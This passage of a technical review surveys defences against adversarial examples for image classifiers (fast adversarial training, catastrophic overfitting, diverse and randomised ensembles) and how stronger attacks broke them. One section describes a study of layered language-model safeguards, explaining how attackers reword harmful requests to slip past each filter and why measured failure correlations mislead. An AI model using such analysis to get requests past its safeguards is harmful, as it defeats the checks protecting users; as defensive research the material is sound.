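Wong and colleagues thought that the random start worked by adding variety to the training perturbations. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so a network might learn to resist only changes of exactly that size. They supported this explanation with the finding that PGD attacks on collapsed networks tended to produce intermediate changes.

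Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel change out to the full budget. This removes the variety, but accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. Their own explanation is that the random start makes the training perturbation shorter. The random step and the gradient step partly cancel, and for a gradient step of α and an image with d pixel values, the expected Euclidean length satisfies

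$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the random start shortens the perturbation from 8/255 to about 7.1/255 per pixel value. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over a shorter distance. If this is the random start's only benefit, a slightly shorter FGSM step without randomness should work about as well, and it did. With early stopping in all cases, accuracy was 45.35% with a step of 7/255, 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain FGSM.

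Shortening the step only moves the failure to a larger perturbation budget. Plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and adding the random start made it work up to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy was 0% again.

Perturbation length can't fully explain the collapse, though. N-FGSM, a later method, uses stronger noise and doesn't project the result back into the budget, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes. That should make the perturbations longer, yet the method resists collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) treats it as the loss of features that several classes share, but that loss seems to me more a description of the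 collapsed network than a cause.

### Penalties that keep the gradient useful

To measure how bent the loss is, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine between the two is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the gradients are unrelated. In the collapse around epoch 23, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Their penalty, GradAlign, acts on this quantity directly:

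$$\lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta} \left[ 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \right) \right]$$

Here η is the random displacement and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the direction of the gradients, so training cannot satisfy GradAlign by shrinking them. It keeps FGSM accurate, and training on the FGSM examples provides the robustness. The penalty alone provides none, since a linear classifier has perfect alignment and can still be fragile.

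These are CIFAR-10 accuracies under 50-step PGD, averaged over five runs without early stopping. Each network was tested at the same perturbation budget it was trained with.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
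| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 16/255, two-step PGD collapsed in some runs but not in others, which gave it a standard deviation of 14 points. GradAlign prevented these collapses too. At 8/255, where two-step PGD was stable, GradAlign brought no gain.

A penalty that shapes gradients could itself produce masking, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy was 44.54% with GradAlign and 42.80% with the random start, about three and two points below the PGD figures respectively, so GradAlign kept most of its advantage. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, so there was nothing to repair. At 6/255, oddly, the random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%.

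Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, began with the observable signs of gradient masking. In a PGD-trained network, the loss rises steadily as the FGSM budget grows, and one-step and many-step adversarial examples of the same image produce similar logits. In an FGSM-trained network, the loss stops rising steadily, and the two sets of logits diverge once masking begins. The first of their three regularisers therefore penalises the distance between those logits. They report robustness comparable to that of many-step training.

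### Results up to 2026

Comparisons between these methods were hard to trust when each paper used its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty fast methods under one protocol, running each three times. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at the usual budget.

| Method | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% |
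| FGSM with random start | 48.27% | 43.09% |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77% |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99% |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% |
| ELLE | 47.19% | 32.46% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% |

Plain FGSM doesn't score zero because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, and that checkpoint usually predates any collapse. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for unaltered and altered images, beats PGD training with weight averaging by half a point under 50-step PGD but falls 0.4 points short under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao say that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 those methods surpass only the version without weight averaging, which scored 44.33%.

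ELLE adds a penalty that encourages a locally linear loss, but its AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. If two runs were alike, the figures imply about 47% for each and 3% for the third. Yet the average under 50-step PGD is 47.19%, so a network with almost no robustness apparently passed both checkpoint selection and a fairly long PGD attack. This suggests that a penalty against gradient masking does not always prevent it.

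Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse of plain FGSM training batch by batch. The steep part lasted about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness. Three steps of 2/255 cover only 6/255, so that attack couldn't reach the edge of the perturbation budget from the original image. Anyone who checks for collapse with too weak an attack will therefore see an improvement.

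The training loss does not signal the collapse either. Pan measured it along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, while robust accuracy fell by about 70% of its starting value. Minimising the loss therefore does not pull the network back to robust weights once it starts to drift.

The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. Pan combined this with two penalties on the difference between the logits for an unaltered image and its one-step adversarial version, one of which has the same form as adversarial logit pairing. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs without resets collapsed, but none of the four with resets did, and their AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% for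 PGD training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method reached 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point above PGD training. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

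## Ensembles trained to disagree

Ensemble adversarial training uses several networks during training but produces a single classifier. Other defences keep several networks and combine their predictions on every input. Many of these defences train the networks to differ, in the hope that an altered image that fools one will not fool the rest.

### The case for diversity

Take a two-class problem and three classifiers that vote. Suppose an altered image fools each of them with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if the image fools exactly two members or all three:

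$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

The probability falls to 0.163 with five members and to 0.026 with 21, even though no individual member improves.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a general version. (A Rashomon set is the collection of models that fit the data about equally well.) If each of k models fails with probability at most p, where p is below one half and k is odd, and if the failures are independent, then

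$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le \left( 2\sqrt{p(1-p)} \right)^k$$

At p = 0.3, the number in brackets is 0.917. The bound is loose, since it gives 0.77 for three models when the exact value is 0.216, but it shrinks exponentially with the number of models voting.

Diversity might also avoid the main drawback of adversarial training, which is lower accuracy on unaltered images. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that ordinary networks rely partly on non-robust features, meaning patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can destroy. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these features. An ensemble could still use them if each member relied on different ones.

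### The attacker chooses the input

The theorem assumes that members fail independently, and there is good reason to doubt that real networks do. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features. Suppose that on 20% of images one change fools every possible member, and that on the other images each member fails independently with probability 0.125. Each member still fails 30% of the time, but a majority vote of three fails 23.4% of the time, and adding more members can't reduce that below 20%.

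Hsu and colleagues also prove a much weaker bound for correlated failures. With p = 0.3 and a correlation of up to 0.1 between any two members' failures, the bound levels off at 0.34 however many models vote, which is worse than a single model's failure rate of 0.3. The ensemble's true failure rate may be far lower, but even with this slight correlation, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement over a single model.

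Independent errors among the members on any one altered image would not be enough either, because the attacker can choose the image. If ten changes each had an independent 0.216 chance of fooling the majority, at least one would work with probability 0.91, and a gradient attack searches through far more than ten.

Hsu and colleagues concede that attackers may target several models at once, but consider this difficult in practice because such attacks take a lot of computation and a change that fools every model may not exist. However, their supporting experiments use decision trees, and their main proposal is to switch to another model after discovering an attack. An ensemble of neural networks is easier to attack because the attacker needs to compute only one gradient per member to get the gradient of the average output.

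### Weak defences in combination

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knows the defence.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. If the three outputs differ too much, it rejects the image. The two methods should complement each other, because reducing colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks that ignored the defence.

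The "specialists+1" ensemble uses 21 networks to classify the ten digits. One generalist covers all ten. Each digit also has two specialists, one for the digits it is most often mistaken for under FGSM attack and one for the remaining digits. Disagreement among the networks lowers the ensemble's confidence, which should expose an altered image.

The last combination consists of three detectors that separate research groups designed without intending them to be used together. It rejects an image if any detector flags it.

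The table shows the average Euclidean distance that an attack needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence and dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

He and colleagues found a successful adversarial change for every image they tried against feature squeezing and the specialists. The generalist and all the relevant specialists even agreed on the wrong label for the altered digits. Combining defences did increase the distance an attack had to move an image, by 81% for the specialists and about 60% for the detectors, but the distances were tiny to begin with. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, almost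 ten times the 0.18 needed against the three detectors together.

On CIFAR-10, the feature squeezing combination was easier to fool than colour reduction alone, even though an image that passes the combined check should nearly always fool the colour-reduced classifier too. The attack on colour reduction alone therefore probably missed adversarial examples closer to the original images, so the 0.945 overstates how much colour reduction protects.

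To find out why combining the detectors helped so little, He and colleagues attacked each one separately and tested the resulting examples on the other two. One detector looks for unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer. Examples made against the other two detectors fooled it 96% and 92% of the time, while examples made against it fooled them only 21% and 18% of the time. It therefore added almost nothing to the other two, although they did add something to it.

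*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that weak defences can complement each other if they are numerous and varied enough. Each member trains on images altered by a different transformation, such as rotation or compression, and the members vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) examined an ensemble of this type with 72 transformations. Among members whose transformations can be undone, such as flips and rotations, PGD examples transferred 59.71% of the time on average. Attacking one of these members lowered the whole ensemble's accuracy to an average of 32.64%.

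Members with irreversible transformations did better, at around 50%, but adding more of them made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the irreversible transformations and hardly at all from the number of members. This may overstate the robustness, because irreversible steps such as compression and colour reduction also block the gradient, and they tested those ensembles only with transferred examples. An attack that replaced the blocked steps with smooth approximations, as BPDA does, might have left much less robustness.

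### A penalty on the runners-up

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes training the members of an ensemble to disagree about the wrong classes while still agreeing on the right one. Suppose an altered picture of a cat fools all three members of an ensemble, and each gives 0.4 to "cat" and 0.6 to a wrong class. If the wrong class is the same for all three, it averages 0.6 and the ensemble is wrong. If it is different for each member, each wrong class averages only 0.2, and "cat" wins with 0.4.

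The training loss for an ensemble of M members is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar{p}) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2$$

Here L_m is the cross-entropy loss of member m, and H is the entropy of the combined prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. To compute the volume, the trainer removes the right class from each member's list of probabilities, rescales each remaining list to length 1, and measures the volume that the lists span. For two members, the squared volume is 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 0 if both members put all their remaining probability on "dog", and 1 if one puts it all on "dog" and the other on "frog".

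This penalty can fail because training applies it to unaltered images, where the wrong classes usually share very little probability. Rescaling these probabilities removes information about their size, so small changes to them can satisfy the volume term without moving any decision boundary. The entropy term keeps more probability on the wrong classes, but it doesn't stop an attacker from pushing every member towards the same wrong class.

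Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, roughly a third of the customary 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues included this ensemble in their 2020 study and found two strange results. At a budget of 0.02, its reported accuracy was 30.4%, above the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model, although the penalty uses no adversarial examples. PGD also fooled the ensemble less often than nearly the same attack without a random start. Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. They had run for ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so they could use the full budget only if every step went in the same direction.

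Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the evaluation of the released ensemble in stages, at the same budget of 0.01:

| Change to the evaluation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of ten | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

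Changing only the attack's step size removed nearly half of the claimed accuracy. Most of the gain therefore came from an attack that had not converged, and Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training loss that should hide gradients. PGD stopped improving by 250 steps, so they needed another attack for the few images it had not broken. That attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and works back towards the original. The defence's original evaluation used many attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD and failed along with it.

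In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) still repeat the original claim that the penalty is effective, six years after the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Their own ensemble faces an attacker who sees only the predicted labels, where diversity is more likely to help.

### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami borrowed the idea for their 2019 defence from communications, where redundant bits let a receiver correct errors in a message. Each class gets a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and each network in the ensemble learns to predict one bit of it. One network might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes, and another might split the ten differently. The ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' combined output.

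Four bits are enough to give ten classes different codewords, and any further bits add redundancy. If every pair of codewords differs in at least seven places, the ensemble can get three bits wrong and still choose the right class. Noise on a telephone line flips bits more or less at random, but an attacker can target the bits where the right codeword differs from the one closest to it, so four errors could be enough to make the ensemble choose the wrong class.

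Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to reduce any ten-class classifier to about 10%. Verma and Swami had interpreted the same curve as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell as the budget grew, but it should have fallen much further.

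The cause was numerical instability. The code put each network's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then took a logarithm before combining the outputs. The loss used for the attack took a second logarithm. The resulting instability probably ruined the gradients, much as saturated probabilities did in defensive distillation.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the last sigmoid and the logarithm from the function they attacked and switched to Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with several random starts. The networks had not changed, so the 52 points of accuracy lost to these attacks had never reflected robustness.

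### Members with different precision

EMPIR, which Sen and colleagues published in 2020, gets its diversity from the arithmetic inside the networks. The CIFAR-10 version has three members that vote. One uses full precision. Another stores its weights in 4 bits and its activations in 2 bits, which allows only four different activation values. The third uses 2 bits for both. A tiny change to an image often disappears when a network rounds its activations, and since the members round differently, the same change might not fool all of them. (The cost of running three networks comes up later.)

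Rounding has no useful gradient, so the designers anticipated the obvious concern about gradient masking and used a smooth substitute when computing gradients. They reported 13.5% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three members' probabilities for 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a smaller budget of 0.031.

Accuracy should be higher at a smaller budget, so the original attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The new attack wasn't well matched to the defence. EMPIR decides by majority, so an attacker needs to fool only two of its three members, but optimising the average also puts effort into fooling the third. Tramèr and colleagues had expected to need a better attack, but this one was enough.

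They had picked these three ensemble defences because they seemed the strongest. None kept more than 5% accuracy at the budget tested.

### Gradients that point in different directions

The runner-up penalty, the codewords and the mixed precision all make members differ in their outputs or arithmetic, in the hope that their weaknesses will also differ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) targets the weaknesses more directly. An attack on one member follows the input gradient of that member's loss. If a second member's gradient points in a different direction, the resulting change to the input should hardly raise the second member's loss.

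Write g_a for the input gradient of member a's loss. The penalty compares every pair of members by the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\left( \cos(g_a, g_b) \right)$$

The exponential gives the most similar pair the most weight, so the formula smoothly approximates the largest cosine. Ideally the cosine would be −1, where any step that raises one member's loss lowers the other's. Only an ensemble of two can reach that, because three directions cannot all be opposite to one another. With five members, the lowest cosine that all pairs can share is −0.25, so in practice the penalty pushes the gradients towards being roughly perpendicular.

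ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, which leaves many zeros in the gradients and little signal for training. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore use leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

They claim robustness only against transfer attacks and report no white-box results. In their tests, the attacker knows the architecture and the training data, trains a separate ensemble of five networks, and uses it to craft adversarial inputs for the target. The table shows the accuracy of a target ensemble of five small ResNets on CIFAR-10, under the most damaging of five attacks in each case.

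| Training of the target ensemble | Unaltered images | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Gradient diversity | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Gradient diversity clearly makes transfer attacks harder, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about five points. Ensemble adversarial training does better on all three measures. Adding gradient diversity to it still raises accuracy by 5.4 points at the smaller budget and 15.8 at the larger one, which is the best argument for the penalty.

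The experimental set-up may make these gains look larger than they are. The diverse ensembles also trained on noisy copies of the images, and Kariyappa and Qureshi mention no such noise for the ordinary ensemble, so the noise may account for some of the gain. Most of the attacks also took at most ten steps.

An independent test was less favourable. Yang and colleagues trained three-member ensembles with gradient diversity and with the runner-up penalty, following the released code or the published settings. They selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every member classified correctly, attacked one member at a time with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other members. With the runner-up penalty, 60% to 70% of the examples transferred, and with gradient diversity, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members.

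### Why smoothness matters as well

For linear classifiers, whose slopes are simply their weights, the link between transfer and gradient similarity is exact. Suppose an attacker moves an image a Euclidean distance r in the most damaging direction for classifier A, with weights w_A. Hsu and colleagues show that the margin by which classifier B gets the image right then changes by

$$-\,r\,\|w_B\|_2 \cos(w_A, w_B)$$

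If the two lists of weights are perpendicular, the attack on A doesn't affect B at all.

In a network, curvature matters too. Take a step of length r along member A's gradient, and let ν be the largest curvature of member B's loss along the way. Then

$$L_B(x+\delta) - L_B(x) \;\le\; r\,\|g_B\|_2 \cos(g_A, g_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2$$

Gradient diversity controls only the first term. Perpendicular gradients make that term zero, but a curvature of 0.05 still lets B's loss rise by 1.6 over eight steps. That could take it from 0.1 to 1.7, well past the 0.69 at which a two-class answer flips. With a tenth of that curvature, the loss can rise by only 0.16, so B stays correct. This may help explain why many examples still transferred in Yang and colleagues' test.

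*TRS* (2021) therefore trains the members of an ensemble to have different gradients and to be smooth. The results for curvature penalties showed that smoothness is useful by itself, so a gain under white-box attack from such an ensemble would not necessarily come from the disagreement.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) independently tested three CIFAR-10 ensembles of three members each, one trained with TRS, one with DVERGE and one with the runner-up penalty. Adversarial examples made for one member often failed on the others, which is the aim of these methods, but no member was robust on its own. The paper also found that when one member was chosen at random for each input, a standard attack made the TRS and DVERGE ensembles look much more robust than they were.

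### DVERGE

DVERGE blocks transfer by training each member on images that fool the others. To build such an image, the trainer takes two training pictures, say a cat and a truck, and changes the cat slightly until one of member A's hidden layers responds almost as it does to the truck. The result still looks like a cat, but member A tends to classify it as a truck. The other members then learn to label it a cat.

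In symbols, let x be the truck, x_s the cat and y_s the label "cat", and let x′_j(x, x_s) be the altered cat made with member j. Member i then minimises

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{j \neq i} L_i\left( x'_j(x, x_s),\, y_s \right)$$

The members of a DVERGE ensemble take turns training, so each one keeps adapting to the current weaknesses of the others. Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training instead trains only one network and keeps the others fixed. Because no DVERGE member trains on attacks against itself, each can lower its loss by relying on different non-robust features from the rest, without becoming robust.

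DVERGE defends well against transferred attacks. Only 3% to 6% of adversarial examples transferred between its members, compared with 60% to 70% under the runner-up penalty in the same test. Yang and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble with examples made on separate, ordinarily trained ensembles. They made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE with three members beat ensembles of up to eight members trained ordinarily, with the runner-up penalty or with gradient diversity. Adding members improved DVERGE further. Training it takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

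DVERGE was also the most robust of these ensembles under white-box attack, but Yang and colleagues describe that robustness as "still quite low". They expected this because the method spreads weaknesses among the members without removing them. DVERGE combined with adversarial training had higher accuracy on unaltered images and under transfer attacks than adversarial training alone, but lower accuracy under white-box attacks that allowed larger perturbations. They attribute this to the members' limited capacity, since whatever capacity they use for diverse non-robust features is unavailable for robust ones.

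### What perpendicular gradients are worth against a white-box attack

Blocking transfer between members can leave an ensemble with little protection, as an idealised example shows. Suppose three linear classifiers each use a different third of the pixels. Their gradients are perpendicular, and an attack computed on one member changes only pixels that the other two ignore, so nothing transfers. But if the attacker's budget limits each pixel separately, the attacker can change all the pixels at once. This harms each member as much as attacking it alone would, so the lack of transfer gives no protection.

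The defender does better if all three members use every pixel, with equally large slopes whose signs are unrelated. The attacker moves each pixel in the direction that pushes at least two members towards an error. For any given member, this is the right direction for the attack on three quarters of the pixels and the wrong one on the rest, so the attack has half its full effect on each member. Fooling all three therefore takes twice the budget needed for one.

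Doubling the budget sounds useful, but fragile networks start from a very low level. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, an average change of 0.013 per pixel value was enough to push an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into a chosen wrong class. Twice that is 0.026, still inside the customary budget of 0.031. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it agrees with the results. Diverse gradients can block most transfer attacks, while a white-box attacker who accounts for every member needs only a somewhat larger change. (Members that are already robust start from a better position, and a later section takes them up.)

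### Measuring disagreement

Even without an attacker, disagreement among members is only a rough guide to how good an ensemble is. An attacker also makes disagreement harder to measure, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows for a different kind of ensemble. Developers often surround a language model with several safeguards, such as an input filter and a second model that judges the answer, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven such safeguards on 100 harmful requests.

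If two safeguards let the same input through with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then both fail with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.3, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.09 if their failures are independent and 0.195 if the correlation between their failures is 0.5. The formula is exact only when both safeguards receive the same input.

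One way to measure how the failures of two safeguards correlate is to attack each separately and compare which requests get through. If the attacker adapts to each safeguard, however, the same request will be worded differently for each. The correlation then shows only whether both safeguards have trouble with the same requests, so it no longer belongs in the formula. Both might fail on every request, each with a different wording, while a system that uses both blocks all of those wordings.

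Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities: whether attackers can get the same requests past both safeguards, whether both fail on the same wording, and how often an attack on the complete system succeeds. None of these can substitute for another. Image ensembles need the same distinction. DVERGE's 3% to 6% measures failures on shared inputs that were made to fool one member, not how often an attack on the average of all members succeeds.

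As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a language model with no safeguards. The successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.620, since some requests are easier to get through than others. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the uncertainty. Without this baseline, a reader might conclude from a correlation of 0.6 that two safeguards share a flaw. In image ensembles, pictures close to a decision boundary could similarly raise the correlation between members that share no flaw.

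Measuring the members one at a time also underestimated the complete system's failure rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates from the separate parts were lower than the measured rate in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

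## Choosing a model at random for each input

When an ensemble votes or averages, an attacker who knows all its members can work out how it will classify any altered image. A randomised ensemble draws one member at random for each input and returns only that member's output. The attacker may know every member and the probability of drawing it, but has to finish altering the image before the draw.

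The ensemble is then right about an altered image with some probability. If it draws member i with probability αᵢ, its expected accuracy on an image x′ of class y is

$$A(x') = \sum_i \alpha_i \, [h_i(x') = y]$$

where hᵢ(x′) is member i's answer and the bracket is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Robust accuracy is the average of this over the test images, after the attacker has pushed it as low as possible on each.

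Suppose the attacker can fool either of two members on an image, but no single change within the budget fools both. Each member alone has zero robust accuracy on that image, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives 50%. With three equally likely members, a random draw can do worse or better than a vote. If no change fools more than one member, the vote is always right and the draw is right two thirds of the time. If some change fools two members but none fools all three, the vote fails and the draw is right one third of the time.

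### A game between defender and attacker

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this idea. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a change for every image. One version subtracts a small penalty λ from the attacker's score for each image altered. Without a penalty, attackers have no reason to leave any image alone, even one they cannot get misclassified, and the game can settle into a trivial equilibrium.

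With the penalty and no randomness, the game has no stable outcome, because once the defender adapts to the best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any classifier h₁, some mixture of h₁ and a second classifier, h₂, does better than h₁ alone. The second classifier is the best response to the best attack on h₁, and the mixture uses it only occasionally.

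In the proof, h₂ gives the opposite answer to h₁ in a strip along one side of the boundary, as wide as the attacker's budget, and agrees with h₁ everywhere else. If h₁ assigns the strip to class A, an attack that moves a class B image into the strip fails whenever the ensemble draws h₂. But class A images from further inside class A's region become vulnerable, because the attacker can move them into the strip, where h₂ misclassifies them. This second attack works only when the ensemble draws h₂. If the probability of drawing h₂ is below λ, the penalty for moving these images exceeds the expected gain, so the attacker leaves them alone.

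The theorem therefore depends heavily on the penalty. It requires the probability of drawing h₂ to be below λ, and the guaranteed gain is that probability times the share of images that benefit, so the gain approaches zero as λ does. The theorem doesn't cover the standard threat model, which has a fixed budget and no penalty. Pinot and colleagues also rule out attackers who randomise, but this doesn't weaken the theorem, because a random attack against a fixed mixture only achieves the average of the attacks it draws from, and the best single attack does at least as well.

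*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proved that if the defender and the attacker can both randomise, it doesn't matter who moves first. The lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can force. The proof doesn't establish how far this error rate is below the best single classifier's.

A small example in the original paper suggests the gain may be modest. An attacker can fool a simple classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, which leaves seven. Choosing between the simple classifier and a second one with equal probability leaves two attacks that always work and nine that work half the time, or 6.5 successful attacks on average.

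### Boosted adversarial training

To build such a mixture from neural networks, Pinot and colleagues proposed boosted adversarial training:

1. Train a first network with ordinary PGD adversarial training.
2. Compute adversarial examples against it for the whole training set.
3. Train a second network on those examples in the ordinary way, with no further attacks.
4. For each input, use the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

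They chose the weights by trying several values. At the usual budget of 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 83% to 80%.

Some of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the choice of baseline. Pinot and colleagues had two versions of the first network, one with 42% accuracy under attack and one with 46%. The mixture that reached 55% contained the 46% version, but the 13-point gain is measured against the 42% version. The two mixtures gained nine and ten points over the first networks they contained.

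The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. The attack averaged the two members' logits with the correct weights and ran for 100 steps from three random starts. Using 200 steps did not improve it. Accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, which Pinot and colleagues took as proof that the defence did not mask gradients.

### Logits or probabilities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, found a flaw in attacking the average of the members' logits. The ensemble never adds up those logits, so such an attack can succeed against the average without making the ensemble err more often.

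An example with two classes shows how. The first member has weight 0.8 and gives the right class a logit 1 higher than the wrong class, a gap of 1. The second has weight 0.2 and a gap of 10, since an ordinarily trained network may be much more confident. The attacker can make either of two changes to the input, but not both. Change u lowers the first member's gap from 1 to −0.5, and change v lowers the second member's gap from 10 to −10. Each change leaves the other member's gap as it was.

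| Image | Average logit gap | Average probability of the right class | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.8 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Change u | 1.6 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Change v | −1.2 | 0.58 | 80% |

An attacker who minimises the average logit gap picks v and fools the member that the ensemble seldom uses. Minimising the average probability leads to u, the right choice, because a probability can't fall below zero. Once the attacker has fooled a member, pushing it further barely lowers the average.

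Zhang and colleagues trained a boosted pair of nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked it in two ways, by averaging the networks' logits and by averaging their probabilities. The pair kept 60.72% accuracy under the first attack and 37.37% under the second. A single adversarially trained network of the same design had 45.08%, so adding the second network had apparently reduced robustness.

One of the usual warning signs had been detectable. Adversarial examples computed for the first member alone left the pair with 54.60% accuracy, lower than its accuracy under the attack on the whole ensemble.

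### When gradients cancel

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an attack that averages the members' losses, another common choice, can fail even when both members are linear. They prove that every step of this attack is the same as a PGD step against a single linear classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. The blended weights may not resemble any member's, and may even be zero.

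A one-dimensional version of their example has two members with the scores

$$f_1(x) = 1 + x, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x$$

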